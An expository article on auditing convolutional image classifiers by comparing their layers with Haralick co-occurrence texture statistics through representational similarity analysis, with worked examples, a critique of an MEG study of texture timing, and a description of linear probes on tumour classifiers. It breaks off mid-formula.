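# Comparing convolutional network layers with Haralick texture statistics to audit what image classifiers encode

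## How texture statistics and representational similarity analysis work

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "grassland" or "tumour", to a photograph or scan. Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic. They are hard to check because their constants come from training on labelled examples instead of from a programmer. A network might tell cats from elephants by their outlines or by the look of their fur and hide, and both methods can be equally accurate on ordinary photographs. Auditors therefore examine the numbers inside a network for signs of which image properties it encodes.

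In image analysis, texture means the fine pattern of light and dark across a surface, such as the grain of wood, as distinct from an object's outline or overall brightness. In 1973 Robert Haralick and colleagues at the University of Kansas defined a set of texture measurements that can be computed directly from the pixels. An auditor can compute these measurements for a set of images, record a network's internal responses to the same images, and check whether images with similar texture also produce similar responses. This technique, called representational similarity analysis (RSA), comes from neuroscience. No published study appears to have run exactly this comparison with all the controls it needs, so the available evidence comes from studies that ran part of it or something close to it.

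### Counting pairs of grey levels

The simplest statistic of a grey image is its histogram, the number of pixels at each brightness. It carries no information about texture, because shuffling the pixels leaves it unchanged. Haralick's descriptors are computed from pairs of pixels. Haralick, Dinstein and Shanmugam (1973) correctly identified 89% of test photomicrographs of sandstone, 82% of test aerial photographs and 83% of test satellite images with these descriptors in *Textural features for image classification*.

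A technical report from January of the same year, Shanmugam, Haralick and Bosley (1973), in *Land Use Classification Using Texture Information in ERTS-A MSS Imagery*, shows the construction on a 4 by 4 image with four grey levels, 0 to 3:

```
0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1
0 2 2 2
2 2 3 3
```

The analyst first fixes an offset, here one pixel horizontally. Each row then contains three neighbouring pairs, which makes twelve in the whole image. Shanmugam and colleagues count every pair in both directions, so a 0 beside a 1 adds one to the cell (0,1) and one to the cell (1,0). That gives 24 counts and a symmetric table, the co-occurrence matrix (often abbreviated GLCM, for grey-level co-occurrence matrix):

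| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **1** | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Dividing each cell by 24 turns the counts into relative frequencies p(i,j), the share of neighbouring pairs that have grey level i at one end and j at the other. Each Haralick descriptor boils this table down to a single number. Four of them matter most here. Because the table is symmetric, its rows and columns have the same mean μ and the same variance σ², and the formulas are:

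$$\text{contrast} = \sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, p(i,j)$$

$$\text{correlation} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{(i-\mu)(j-\mu)\, p(i,j)}{\sigma^2}$$

$$\text{energy} = \sum_{i,j} p(i,j)^2$$

$$\text{homogeneity} = \sum_{i,j} \frac{p(i,j)}{1+(i-j)^2}$$

Contrast is the average squared difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels, so it rises with the number of edges and the size of their brightness steps. Correlation is the correlation coefficient between a pixel's brightness and its neighbour's. It ranges from −1, where bright pixels always sit beside dark ones, to 1, where neighbours always match. Energy is higher when a few kinds of pair account for most of the counts. Homogeneity gives full weight to pairs of equal brightness and less to unequal ones, so it tends to fall as contrast rises. For the image above, contrast is 0.58, correlation 0.72, energy 0.15 and homogeneity 0.81.

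Feature names vary between papers. Energy is called the "angular second moment" in the original papers. Shanmugam and colleagues describe it as a measure of homogeneity, and their appendix lists what later authors call homogeneity as the "inverse moment". The formula for homogeneity also varies. Hatamimajoumerd and Talebpour (2021), in *The neural correlates of image texture in the human vision using magnetoencephalography*, divide by 1+|i−j| without squaring the difference. This changes the value only from 0.81 to 0.82 on the 4 by 4 image and makes no difference on an image with two grey levels, but the gap grows with the number of levels.

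The 1973 report gives values for two satellite patches, each 64 by 64 pixels. Averaged over directions, energy is 0.009 for a patch of grassland and 0.082 for a patch of mostly water, because the water is nearly uniform and a few kinds of pair fill its table. The grassland has higher contrast (3.9 against 2.9) and higher correlation (0.63 against 0.53). Shanmugam and colleagues attribute the water's low correlation to noise, because in a constant grey with random speckle, one pixel's value is little use for predicting the next.

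Nobody derived these summaries from a theory of texture. The 1973 report describes feature extraction as "determined intuitively, rationalized heuristically, and later justified pragmatically and empirically". It lists 16 descriptors, though the usual count for Haralick's set is 14. *Scaling laws for Haralick texture features of linear gradients* (2025) notes that critics have called many of them redundant since at least 1980. Redundancy is harmless in a classifier that only has to tell sandstones apart, but it matters more to someone who wants to claim that a network encodes contrast in particular.

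### What the analyst has to choose

A Haralick value belongs to an image together with a set of settings, and different settings can reorder the images.

Analysts first choose the number of grey levels. Photographs usually have 256, which would give a table of 65,536 mostly empty cells, so analysts group the levels into bins. Hatamimajoumerd and Talebpour use eight bins. Haralick and Shanmugam, in *Computer Classification of Reservoir Sandstones*, use sixteen and choose the bin edges so that each level occurs equally often in an image, which removes differences due to lighting, film and developer. Doubling the number of levels roughly doubles the number of levels between two given shades, which roughly quadruples contrast. Energy falls because the counts spread over more cells.

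The offset has a length and a direction. A one-pixel offset captures the finest grain, and longer offsets capture coarser patterns. Rotating an image by 90 degrees swaps its horizontal and vertical values, although the texture is the same. To address this, Haralick and his colleagues (1973) computed each descriptor in four directions (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals) and kept only the average and the range of the four values.

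The choice of region also matters, because a table for the whole picture mixes the animal with the lawn behind it. The Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI), which sets reference definitions for measurements on medical scans, assumes that the analyst has first marked out a region of interest. According to IBSI's *Image features*, no texture matrix of this kind is invariant to scale, so resizing an image can change its descriptors. Since most networks take images at a fixed size, an audit should compute the descriptors from the resized pixels that the network receives, not from the original file.

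### Layers, feature maps and pooling

A convolutional network processes an image in a series of layers. In an early layer, a filter, which is a small grid of weights perhaps three pixels on a side, slides across the image. At each position the network multiplies the weights by the pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The results form a grid called a feature map, whose values are high wherever the image resembles the filter. A layer has many filters and produces one feature map per filter, commonly setting negative values to zero before passing the maps on. Pooling then shrinks each map by keeping only the maximum or average of each small neighbourhood, which loses some information about where a response occurred. The next layer applies its own filters to the pooled maps, so it responds to larger and more complicated patterns, and the last layers turn the result into a score for each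 label. Training adjusts all the weights in small steps to reduce the labelling error. The numbers a layer produces for one image are its activations, and a single layer can easily have a hundred thousand of them.

The auditor has difficulty matching activations to texture descriptors because each image has a hundred thousand activations but perhaps four texture values, with no predefined correspondence between them.

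### Comparing distances instead of units

Neuroscientists had already faced a harder version of the same problem. A functional MRI scanner records blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, while a computational model of vision has artificial units. To test the model against the brain, a researcher would need to know which unit corresponds to which voxel. The same problem arises when comparing two people, or a person and a monkey. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed comparing the distances between activity patterns instead of the patterns themselves. van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, trace this idea to psychologists' notion of a second-order isomorphism, in which a mental image of a square need not be square as long as the relations among mental images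 match the relations among the things they represent. The 2008 paper had been cited over 3,300 times by 2025, according to *The topology of representational geometry*.

Both systems receive the same n images. For each image, each system produces a list of numbers, which may be voxel responses, activations or texture values. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) represents a network layer's lists as a matrix with one row per image and one column per unit, after flattening each image's grid-shaped feature maps into a single row.

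Next the analyst picks a measure of dissimilarity and applies it to every pair of rows. The results fill an n by n table called the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). Two common measures are correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the two rows, and Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences. Correlation distance ignores the overall strength of a response. Van den Bosch and colleagues warn that two images which barely activate a system can therefore have a distance of about 1, because two patterns of pure noise have a correlation near zero. Correlation distance is undefined for a single Haralick descriptor, since each image has only one number, so the natural measure is the absolute difference. An analyst who combines several descriptors has to rescale them first. With eight grey levels, contrast can reach 49 while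 energy never exceeds 1, so contrast would dominate an unscaled Euclidean distance.

In *Representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) describe each image as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. The RDM contains the distances between all pairs of points, and these distances determine the points' arrangement, called the representational geometry. The system treats images that lie close together as nearly the same.

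An RDM is symmetric, and its diagonal is all zeros because the distance from an image to itself is zero. The analyst therefore keeps only the upper triangle, which has n(n−1)/2 entries, or 4,186 for a set of 92 images. Including the diagonal would add n pairs of matching zeros and inflate any correlation between two RDMs.

The last step is to correlate the matching entries in the upper triangles of the two distance tables. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances, because there is seldom reason to expect a linear relation between distances in two such different systems. Spearman's coefficient is the common choice, but they prefer Kendall's tau-a when either table contains many ties, because other rank correlations then tend to favour a crude model with tied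 distances over the true one.

None of these steps requires matching units between systems. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum over units, so shuffling the units leaves the RDM unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues note that Euclidean distances also stay the same when the space is rotated or reflected, or when the same constant is added to every row. The systems can differ in size too, because a layer with a hundred thousand units and a descriptor with one value both produce an n by n table.

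However, the table does not record what the units respond to. Two systems may produce the same distances between images for unrelated reasons, and a reader could not tell this from the two RDMs.

### Significance and the noise ceiling

Ordinary significance tests do not apply to an RDM correlation because the entries are not independent. All n−1 distances involving a given image depend on the same response to that image. The standard test instead shuffles the image labels of one RDM many times and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as high as the observed one. Nili and colleagues set the minimum at seven images, since six allow only 720 orderings, and their software requires twenty. They also call a positive result a very low bar. Many models will explain some of the variance in any given RDM, so we learn little from finding one that does until we compare it with other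 models.

A result that is significant on one set of images may also not hold on another. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that to draw a general conclusion, researchers must treat the images as a random sample from a population and estimate how much the result would vary from sample to sample.

Brain data are noisy, so even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1. The correlation it would reach is called the noise ceiling. Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for this ceiling. For the upper bound, they correlate each subject's RDM with the average RDM of all subjects, which overestimates the ceiling because the average includes that subject's own data. For the lower bound, they leave each subject out of the average in turn. A model that falls below this range has something wrong or missing,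 while a model within it explains as much as the data can show.

Representational similarity analysis suited brain data well because researchers could record only a noisy sample of the activity, in units that matched nothing else, and fitting an explicit mapping between voxels and model units would have required more data. Applying the method to artificial networks took little change. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (2016) computed one RDM for each layer of a network from 118 images and compared it with RDMs from two kinds of brain recording. The procedure has changed little since then. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* (2025) flattens each layer, takes 1 minus the Pearson correlation between images, and correlates the RDMs by rank.

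Only half of the original motive for RSA applies to auditing a network. The auditor has every activation, and a finished network normally gives the same activations each time it receives the same image, so measurement noise doesn't set a ceiling. An auditor could build a substitute for that ceiling from several networks trained from different random starts. The auditor can also alter the image or the weights and run the network again, which a neuroscientist can rarely do with a brain. The auditor still faces the matching problem, which is the reason to use RSA.

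### Three small images

An example small enough to check by hand brings the two tools together. Take three 4 by 4 images made of 0s and 1s. In image A every row reads 0101, which gives vertical stripes one pixel wide. In image B every row reads 0011, so the left half is dark and the right half bright. In image C the rows alternate between 0000 and 1111. With a horizontal offset of one pixel, A contains only unequal pairs and C only equal ones, while in B one pair in three is unequal. The descriptors follow:

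| Image | Contrast | Correlation | Homogeneity | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.833 | 0.278 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Absolute differences between the images give the upper triangle of one RDM per descriptor:

| Pair | Contrast | Correlation | Homogeneity | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0.222 |
| A and C | 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
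| B and C | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0.222 |

Every entry in the correlation RDM is exactly twice the matching entry in the contrast RDM, and every entry in the homogeneity RDM is half the contrast entry. Any correlation coefficient between these RDMs is therefore 1, even though contrast falls from A to C while the other two descriptors rise. Distances have no sign, so an RDM does not show that two descriptors change in opposite directions. If a network layer produced this same pattern of distances, an auditor who had computed only contrast or only correlation would report a perfect match with whichever one they had computed.

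Energy behaves differently. It puts A and C at the same value, because in both images just two cells of the table share all the counts, and its RDM has a Spearman correlation of −0.87 with that of contrast. (Three images are of course far too few for a test. There are six ways to relabel them, so chance alone would produce the best possible match at least one time in six.)

The disagreement between energy and contrast, however, depends on how direction is handled. Image C is image A rotated by 90 degrees. Averaging over the four directions, as Haralick and colleagues advised in 1973, gives contrasts of 0.75, 0.25 and 0.75 for A, B and C, and energies of 0.5, 0.333 and 0.5. In both RDMs, A and C are now at distance zero and B is equally far from each, so the correlation between the RDMs rises from −0.87 to 1.

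### Why contrast and correlation agree

The proportional RDMs are no accident of the example. Contrast is the average of (i−j)² over all neighbouring pairs, and expanding the square gives

$$\text{contrast} = E[i^2] + E[j^2] - 2E[ij],$$

where E stands for an average weighted by p(i,j). In a symmetric table i and j have the same mean and variance, so E[i²] and E[j²] both equal σ²+μ². The definition of correlation, with ρ for its value, rearranges to E[ij] = ρσ²+μ². Substituting, the means cancel:

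$$\text{contrast} = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

The 1973 example image has a variance of 1.04 and a correlation of 0.72, so the right-hand side comes to 0.58, the same contrast as before.

Contrast is therefore determined by the correlation and the variance of the grey levels. In images A, B and C, half the pixels are bright, which fixes the variance at 1/4 and gives contrast = (1−ρ)/2. When the variance differs between images, higher contrast does not always mean lower correlation. The grassland patch had both higher contrast and higher correlation than the water, which is possible only because the grassland's grey levels vary more.

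A common preprocessing step can make contrast and correlation hard to tell apart. To remove differences in lighting, Haralick and Shanmugam made sixteen grey levels occur equally often in each image, which also gave every image nearly the same variance, about 21. By the identity, contrast is then roughly 42.5 × (1−ρ) for every image, so the RDMs of the two descriptors are almost proportional whatever the pictures show. If two descriptors from the same table can be this hard to distinguish, a match between a descriptor and a network layer needs at least as much caution.

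### Where agreement can come from

An auditor who compares layers with Haralick descriptors wants to learn whether texture can be recovered from a layer (the network encodes it) and whether changing the texture would change the label (the network uses it). The RSA score measures how well two tables of distances agree, so it doesn't directly show either. That agreement can arise in at least three ways.

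Shared computation is the least obvious. Take a filter two pixels wide with weights −1 and 1, square its output at each position, and average over the image. The result is the horizontal contrast, exactly. Convolution, a nonlinear step and average pooling are ordinary parts of a network, so an architecture of this kind is already most of the way to a co-occurrence statistic before it has learned anything. The weights need not even be the right ones. For arbitrary weights a and b, the average squared output is, apart from small effects at the image border,

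$$(a^2+b^2)(\sigma^2+\mu^2) + 2ab(\rho\sigma^2+\mu^2).$$

If the images have the same mean and variance, only ρ differs between them, and the distances between outputs are proportional to those in Haralick's correlation, so even a filter with random weights gets a perfect score in the audit. Real layers have more filters and are more complex, but the calculation shows why a trained network's score means little without the score of the same network before training. Gram matrices are texture statistics that researchers compute from products of a network's own feature maps, so they resemble the network's representations even more closely.

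The image set can make two RDMs correlate even when the quantities behind them share no computation. For example, a set might contain fifty patches of grassland and fifty of water, with both colour and contrast distances small within each group and large between the groups. The RDM of a layer that responds only to colour would then correlate strongly with the contrast RDM. Shanmugam and colleagues expected colour to improve their texture-based classifier because the two provide "completely different kinds of information". That may well be true, but colour and texture distances can still match. Analysts can try to remove the shared part with a partial correlation, or choose other images.

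The choice of images matters even in the toy example. Add an image D in which every row reads 0001. Its contrast is 1/3, the same as B's, but its correlation is −0.2 rather than B's 1/3 because fewer of its pixels are bright. Adding D lowers the Spearman correlation between the contrast and correlation RDMs from 1 to 0.85, because D separates the two statistics in a way that the first three images could not.

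The auditor hopes to find that the match between layers and descriptors comes from training. If texture helps to predict the labels, training will tend to push the filters towards it, and the match will rise above that of the untrained network. This rise does not prove that the network learned texture, because training also pulls images with the same label together in the later layers, whatever cue the network used. When labels correlate with texture, as "grassland" and "water" do, a network that learned to recognise coastlines by their shape would also move closer to the Haralick descriptors. To tell such a network from one that learned texture, the auditor needs images whose texture does not predict their label.

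## Haralick descriptors compared with brain recordings of object viewing

Hatamimajoumerd and Talebpour compared Haralick's descriptors with human brain activity by correlating the RDMs of four descriptors with RDMs from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the faint magnetic fields that active neurons produce outside the head. MEG takes a reading every millisecond, so they could determine when each match occurred as well as whether there was one. They concluded that the brain processes the descriptors in a hierarchy, with contrast first, followed by homogeneity, energy and correlation. The evidence for that conclusion is weak, and some of the reasons would apply equally to a comparison with a network.

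### From magnetic fields to a dissimilarity matrix

The recordings come from an earlier experiment, reported in *Resolving human object recognition in space and time* (Cichy, Pantazis and Oliva, 2014). Sixteen people viewed 92 pictures of objects for half a second each while 306 sensors recorded their responses. To keep them attentive, the experimenters asked them to press a button whenever a paper clip appeared. The pictures showed 12 human faces, 12 human body parts, 12 animal faces, 12 animal bodies, 23 natural objects and 21 man-made objects, according to *Deep neural networks and visuo-semantic models explain complementary components* (Jozwik, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2023), which reanalysed the recordings.

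Each showing of a picture yields 306 numbers per millisecond, much of it noise. To reduce the noise, Hatamimajoumerd and Talebpour averaged the 40 showings of each picture in random batches of ten, which left four patterns per picture. To measure how much the responses to two pictures differed, they trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, on three patterns from each picture and tested it on the fourth. They repeated this 100 times with new batches and used the average accuracy as the dissimilarity. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier did no better than guessing which picture the person was looking at. Doing this for all pairs gave a 92 by 92 representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) for every millisecond.

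The researchers built a separate RDM for each of the four texture descriptors. The paper does not specify the offset or direction of the co-occurrence matrices. The researchers then computed Spearman correlations between each texture RDM and the MEG RDMs to get one curve per descriptor of its match to the brain over time. To test significance, they randomly flipped the signs of participants' curves 1,000 times and compared the real result with the flipped ones.

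The four curves peaked at 70, 99, 102 and 114 ms after the picture appeared. For comparison, Cichy and colleagues had already timed several other events in the same recordings. They had also scanned 15 of the 16 people with functional MRI and compared the MEG RDMs with those of V1, the first cortical area to receive visual signals, and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later area involved in object recognition. In the table, the descriptor peaks come from Hatamimajoumerd and Talebpour and the other rows from Cichy and colleagues.

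| Event in the MEG recordings | Peak (ms) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Match with contrast | 70 | none given |
| Match with homogeneity | 99 | none given |
| Match with V1 | 101 | 84–109 |
| Telling individual pictures apart | 102 | 98–107 |
| Match with energy | 102 | none given |
| Match with correlation | 114 | none given |
| Separating natural from artificial objects | 122 | 107–254 |
| Match with IT | 132 | 129–290 |
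| Separating animate from inanimate objects | 157 | 152–302 |

### Do the peaks form a hierarchy?

Hatamimajoumerd and Talebpour argue that contrast and homogeneity are mostly low-level features, while energy and correlation peak later because they contain "more semantic and higher-level information". The table gives little support for this explanation for energy, which peaks 1 ms from the match with V1 and 30 ms before the match with IT. The explanation fits correlation better because its peak, at 114 ms, falls inside the wide interval for separating natural from artificial objects, but correlation also peaks before the match with IT.

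The three later peaks, for homogeneity, energy and correlation, could also be explained by signal quality. The recordings distinguish individual pictures best at around 100 ms, so the MEG RDM has the most signal relative to noise then. Any RDM even modestly related to the brain's will tend to correlate with it best at about that time, and these three all peak within 12 ms of it. Only contrast peaks clearly earlier, at 70 ms, and an early response to contrast is plausible.

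The study reports no test of the differences between peaks. The gap between homogeneity and energy is only 3 ms, and Liesefeld (2018), in *Estimating the Timing of Cognitive Operations With MEG/EEG Latency Measures*, warns that peak latency is often unreliable. Cichy and colleagues did test the gap between V1 and IT by comparing the two latencies across participants, and found the 31 ms difference significant (P = 0.016). The descriptors could have been tested in the same way. Without such a test, the order of the four peaks means little, because they would always come in some order and the study does not predict one in advance.

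If the paper describes its method accurately, its error bars are four times too short and make the peak times look more certain than they are. The paper resamples the 16 participants 1,000 times, finds the peak time of the average curve each time, and takes the standard deviation of those times. That standard deviation already estimates the standard error, but the paper then divides it by the square root of 16. A true standard error of 12 ms would therefore appear as 3 ms.

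Even well-measured peaks would not establish the order of processing. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* compared the eight layers of a trained network, where the order of processing is known, with MEG recordings of 15 people. The order of the peaks followed the order of the layers only modestly (a Spearman correlation of 0.35), and over the first four layers the relation was weakly negative. When the researchers gave the same network random weights, signals still passed from the first layer to the eighth, but the peaks tended to come in the opposite order (−0.6). A late peak therefore shows that a set of distances resembles the brain's distances at a late moment, not that the feature takes more steps to compute. All four Haralick descriptors come from a single table, and none is an input to another.

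Reddy, Cichy and VanRullen (2021) used the same recordings in *Representational Content of Oscillatory Brain Activity during Object Recognition* and distinguished three things that researchers often conflate: how late a representation appears, how high in the visual system it sits, and how complex its content is. The three increase together in a system without feedback, but in the brain, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, so V1 can carry complex information late in a response. Some of the rhythmic activity they analysed matched both V1 in the MRI data and the higher layers of artificial networks.

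The brain may still process texture in a particular order. Orima and Motoyoshi (2021), in *Analysis and Synthesis of Natural Texture Perception From Visual Evoked Potentials*, recorded electrical responses from the scalp while people viewed 166 natural textures and synthetic versions of them. Simple statistics, such as the amount of variation at each spatial scale, correlated with the response from 100 to 250 ms, and more complicated statistics correlated with the response slightly later. This is better evidence for a sequence because the pictures were textures, with no faces or animals to recognise. However, the study did not use Haralick's statistics, so it does not confirm the order of the four descriptors.

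### The clustering with HMAX

Hatamimajoumerd and Talebpour offer a second argument for the hierarchy, using HMAX, a model of early object recognition. Its layers alternate between matching the image against filters, such as short oriented lines, and keeping the strongest response over nearby positions and sizes. The researchers correlated the RDM of each of its four layers with the MEG data, then clustered the four resulting curves with the four Haralick curves by similarity. The first two HMAX layers joined each other, contrast joined the third layer, and homogeneity joined the fourth. Energy then joined the cluster containing homogeneity, and correlation joined last.

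The authors take this as confirmation that contrast comes first. However, if contrast were an early visual feature in HMAX's sense, we might expect it to join the first two layers, which contain the simplest features, and it did not. The stepwise joining is also not evidence of stepwise processing. Agglomerative clustering starts with each curve as its own cluster and merges the closest clusters until one is left, so it produces a nested tree from any data, including noise. The tree is also not an independent check on the hierarchy, because it was built from the same curves whose peaks suggested that hierarchy.

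### Energy and the grey background

Energy correlated significantly with the brain recordings for the longest stretch. In Hatamimajoumerd and Talebpour's view, this is because energy captures the overall texture of an image, while the other three descriptors capture particular aspects of it.

The length of a significant stretch is a poor measure of how long an effect lasts. Hatamimajoumerd and Talebpour used a test that marks the time points that pass a threshold, groups neighbouring ones into clusters, and checks whether a cluster is longer than chance would produce. Because the test gives one result for the whole cluster, it does not support claims about when the effect began or ended, as Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019) point out in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance*. The threshold also affects the result. Hatamimajoumerd and Talebpour used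 P < 0.05, while Cichy and colleagues used P < 0.001 for their curves. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain*, which also uses the more lenient P < 0.05, notes that the test is particularly sensitive to long, weak effects and insensitive to short, strong ones. Hatamimajoumerd and Talebpour also did not test whether energy's correlation outlasted the others by more than chance.

If energy does match the brain for longer, the reason may lie in the pictures and have little to do with texture. They come from a set that Kiani, Esteky and colleagues (2007) made for recordings in monkeys and described in *Object Category Structure in Response Patterns of Neuronal Population*. The objects are cut out, placed on a plain grey background and scaled so that their longer sides are about equal. A round object therefore covers much more of the picture than a thin one.

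Neither paper works out what this does to energy, but the calculation is short. Hatamimajoumerd and Talebpour describe no mask to exclude the background, so assume that they computed the descriptors over the whole picture. Let f be the share of neighbouring pixel pairs that lie entirely in the background. The background is uniform, so all these pairs fall into one cell of the co-occurrence matrix. If we ignore pairs that straddle the object's edge, and pairs inside the object that happen to match the background grey, then

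$$\text{energy} \approx f^2 + (1-f)^2 E_{\text{object}},$$

where E_object is the energy of the object's own surface. Now compare a disc with a pencil ten times as long as it is wide, each in a square picture that just contains it. The disc covers 79% of its square and the pencil 10%, which gives these values:

| Energy of the surface alone | Disc, whole picture | Pencil, whole picture |
|---|---|---|
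| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

Doubling the energy of the surface raises the disc's value from 0.11 to 0.17 and leaves the pencil's unchanged to two decimal places. Changing the outline from disc to pencil raises the value by at least 0.64. In pictures like these, the energy RDM would mostly reflect differences in how much of the frame the objects fill.

The background also affects other descriptors. Each pair of background pixels adds nothing to contrast and counts fully towards homogeneity, so a smaller object lowers contrast and raises homogeneity, all else being equal. Object size therefore influences several descriptors that already depend on each other mathematically, which may partly explain why homogeneity and energy peak so close together.

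Object size would also matter to the brain, since a larger object stimulates more of the visual field. Size probably varies with category too, because faces are compact while limbs and many tools are long and thin. The brain separates faces from bodies most clearly at 136 ms and animate from inanimate objects later, so a descriptor that partly sorted the pictures by outline could stay correlated with the brain well after the first response to texture. I expect this explains at least some of energy's long signal, but testing it would require the pictures. An analyst could compute the descriptors from the object's pixels alone, or build an RDM from the 92 object areas and see how much of the match it accounts for.

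### Overlap, category and what the study establishes

Hatamimajoumerd and Talebpour report no control for overlap among the descriptors. They compared each descriptor's RDM with the MEG data separately, so any structure two descriptors shared counted fully toward both results. They could have used partial correlations, as Reddy and colleagues did to isolate the contributions of V1 and IT, whose RDMs correlated at about 0.3.

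They report no control for object category either. Cichy and colleagues caution that photographs of objects from different categories often also differ in low-level image properties. However, the MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, summarises a 2008 comparison of humans and monkeys in which neither low-level computational models nor early visual cortex grouped the pictures by category as IT did. That makes a strong category confound less likely, though two RDMs can be moderately correlated without either showing visible clusters. A direct check would be to repeat the analysis within each category, as Cichy and colleagues did for the match between MEG and IT, since even the twelve faces would give 66 pairs.

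Jozwik and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that texture carries much of the semantic information in these recordings. They asked people to describe the 92 pictures, sorted the descriptions into colours, textures, shapes, object parts and categories, and used them to predict the brain's RDMs for pictures left out of the fitting. Among the visible features, only object parts, such as "eye", explained the responses of higher visual areas. The comparison is a little uneven, because there were only 12 texture labels but 82 part labels, and a word like "furry" describes texture very differently from a co-occurrence matrix.

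The study still supports a modest finding that distances between pictures in Haralick's descriptors correlate with distances between the brain responses to them, beyond what chance would produce across 16 people. Because the test resampled people and not pictures, the result may not hold for pictures other than these 92. The paper includes no noise ceiling, so it is unclear how much of the explainable structure the descriptors capture. For an auditor, the study provides a working example of the texture side of the comparison, but it compares the descriptors with brain responses rather than a classifier.

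### Replacing the brain with a network

Many of the difficulties above come from measuring a brain. Each picture was shown 40 times to average out noise, which limits how many pictures a study can use. At the pace of Cichy and colleagues, one picture every 1.5 to 2 seconds, showing 1,000 pictures 40 times each would take between 17 and 22 hours per person. Larger brain datasets exist, but they involve compromises. *A large-scale MEG and EEG dataset for object recognition in naturalistic scenes* obtains RDMs for 1,000 categories by averaging the responses within each category over all runs and participants. A network only has to process each picture once, so an auditor can draw on thousands of pictures and choose ones in which texture, object size and category vary independently.

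Because the network's activations don't vary between showings of the same picture, a classifier would tell almost any two pictures apart perfectly, and nearly every entry in the RDM would be 100%. The auditor has to use a distance between activations instead of classifier accuracy.

Hatamimajoumerd and Talebpour had to infer processing stages from latencies because MEG sensors pick up signals from the whole brain at once. An auditor of a feedforward network has access to every unit and knows the order of the layers. The auditor could therefore compute a separate RDM for each layer and test directly whether contrast matches earlier layers than energy does.

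The auditor can also retrain a network on different images or labels, which is impossible with a person. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* retrained one architecture on scenes instead of objects, on randomly assigned labels, and on images of pure noise to find out which of the network's similarities to the brain depended on training.

The problems with the pictures and the descriptors remain when network layers replace brain recordings. A grey background still inflates energy, and the contrast and correlation descriptors overlap just as much. A layer that correlates highly with a descriptor could still be encoding object size or category. Jozwik and colleagues also point out that although we know every computation in a network, we still find it hard to say what its stages represent.

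The 92 pictures would also be a poor choice for auditing most networks. Reddy and colleagues ran them through seven networks trained on ImageNet, whose photographs have natural backgrounds. The cut-out objects all fell in a remote region of each network's representational space, where the correlation distances between them were small and depended more on what the pictures had in common than on how they differed. Subtracting the average activation for 368 other pictures from the same source only partly corrected this.

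A clean measurement also does not show whether training produced the match. In the 2016 comparison, the network with random weights matched V1 better than the trained network did.

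## Haralick descriptors read out of tumour classifiers with trained and random weights

Between 2018 and 2020 a group in Switzerland looked for Haralick's descriptors inside networks that detect tumours, using linear probes rather than comparing distance tables. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, fitted to predict a chosen property of the image. If it predicts the property on images not used in the fitting, the layer encodes that property in a form the next layer could easily extract. *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller, 2018) added a second step meant to show whether the network also uses the property.

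### Fitting a direction to nuclear texture

Pathologists grade breast cancer partly by how much the cell nuclei vary in size, shape and texture. Graziani and colleagues wanted to know whether a classifier relies on the same features. They took ResNet101, a 101-layer convolutional network trained to label everyday photographs from ImageNet, and then fine-tuned it on more than 40,000 patches of lymph node tissue labelled as tumour or non-tumour. The fine-tuned network reached 92.4% accuracy on validation patches, compared with 98.7% for a leading competition entry.

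The probes needed a second set of images, 300 patches of breast tissue in which annotators had outlined the nuclei. With these outlines, the researchers could compute the descriptors from nuclear pixels alone, which avoids the problem that the plain grey background causes in the MEG study. For each patch, they averaged three Haralick descriptors (contrast, correlation and energy) and three measures of shape (area, eccentricity and the Euler number, which depends on the number of holes).

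Write Φ(x) for the activations of one layer in response to patch x, and c(x) for the measured value of a descriptor. Least-squares regression finds the weights v for which

$$c(x) \approx v \cdot \Phi(x).$$

Graziani and colleagues call v a regression concept vector. Moving along this direction in activation space raises the predicted value of the descriptor. The coefficient of determination, R², measures the fit. It is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

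A good fit says nothing about whether the later layers do anything with the information. So the researchers took the network's output f(x), its estimated probability of tumour, and computed how fast it changes when the activations move along v:

$$S(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \Phi(x)} \cdot v.$$

This is the sensitivity. A positive value means that a small step towards higher contrast, say, would raise the tumour probability for that patch. They computed it for 300 lymph node patches and summarised the results in two ways. The TCAV score, borrowed from an earlier method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, is the share of patches with positive sensitivity, so 0.5 means no consistent direction. It ignores the size of the sensitivities, and for that reason they proposed a bidirectional score:

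$$Br = R^2 \times \frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma},$$

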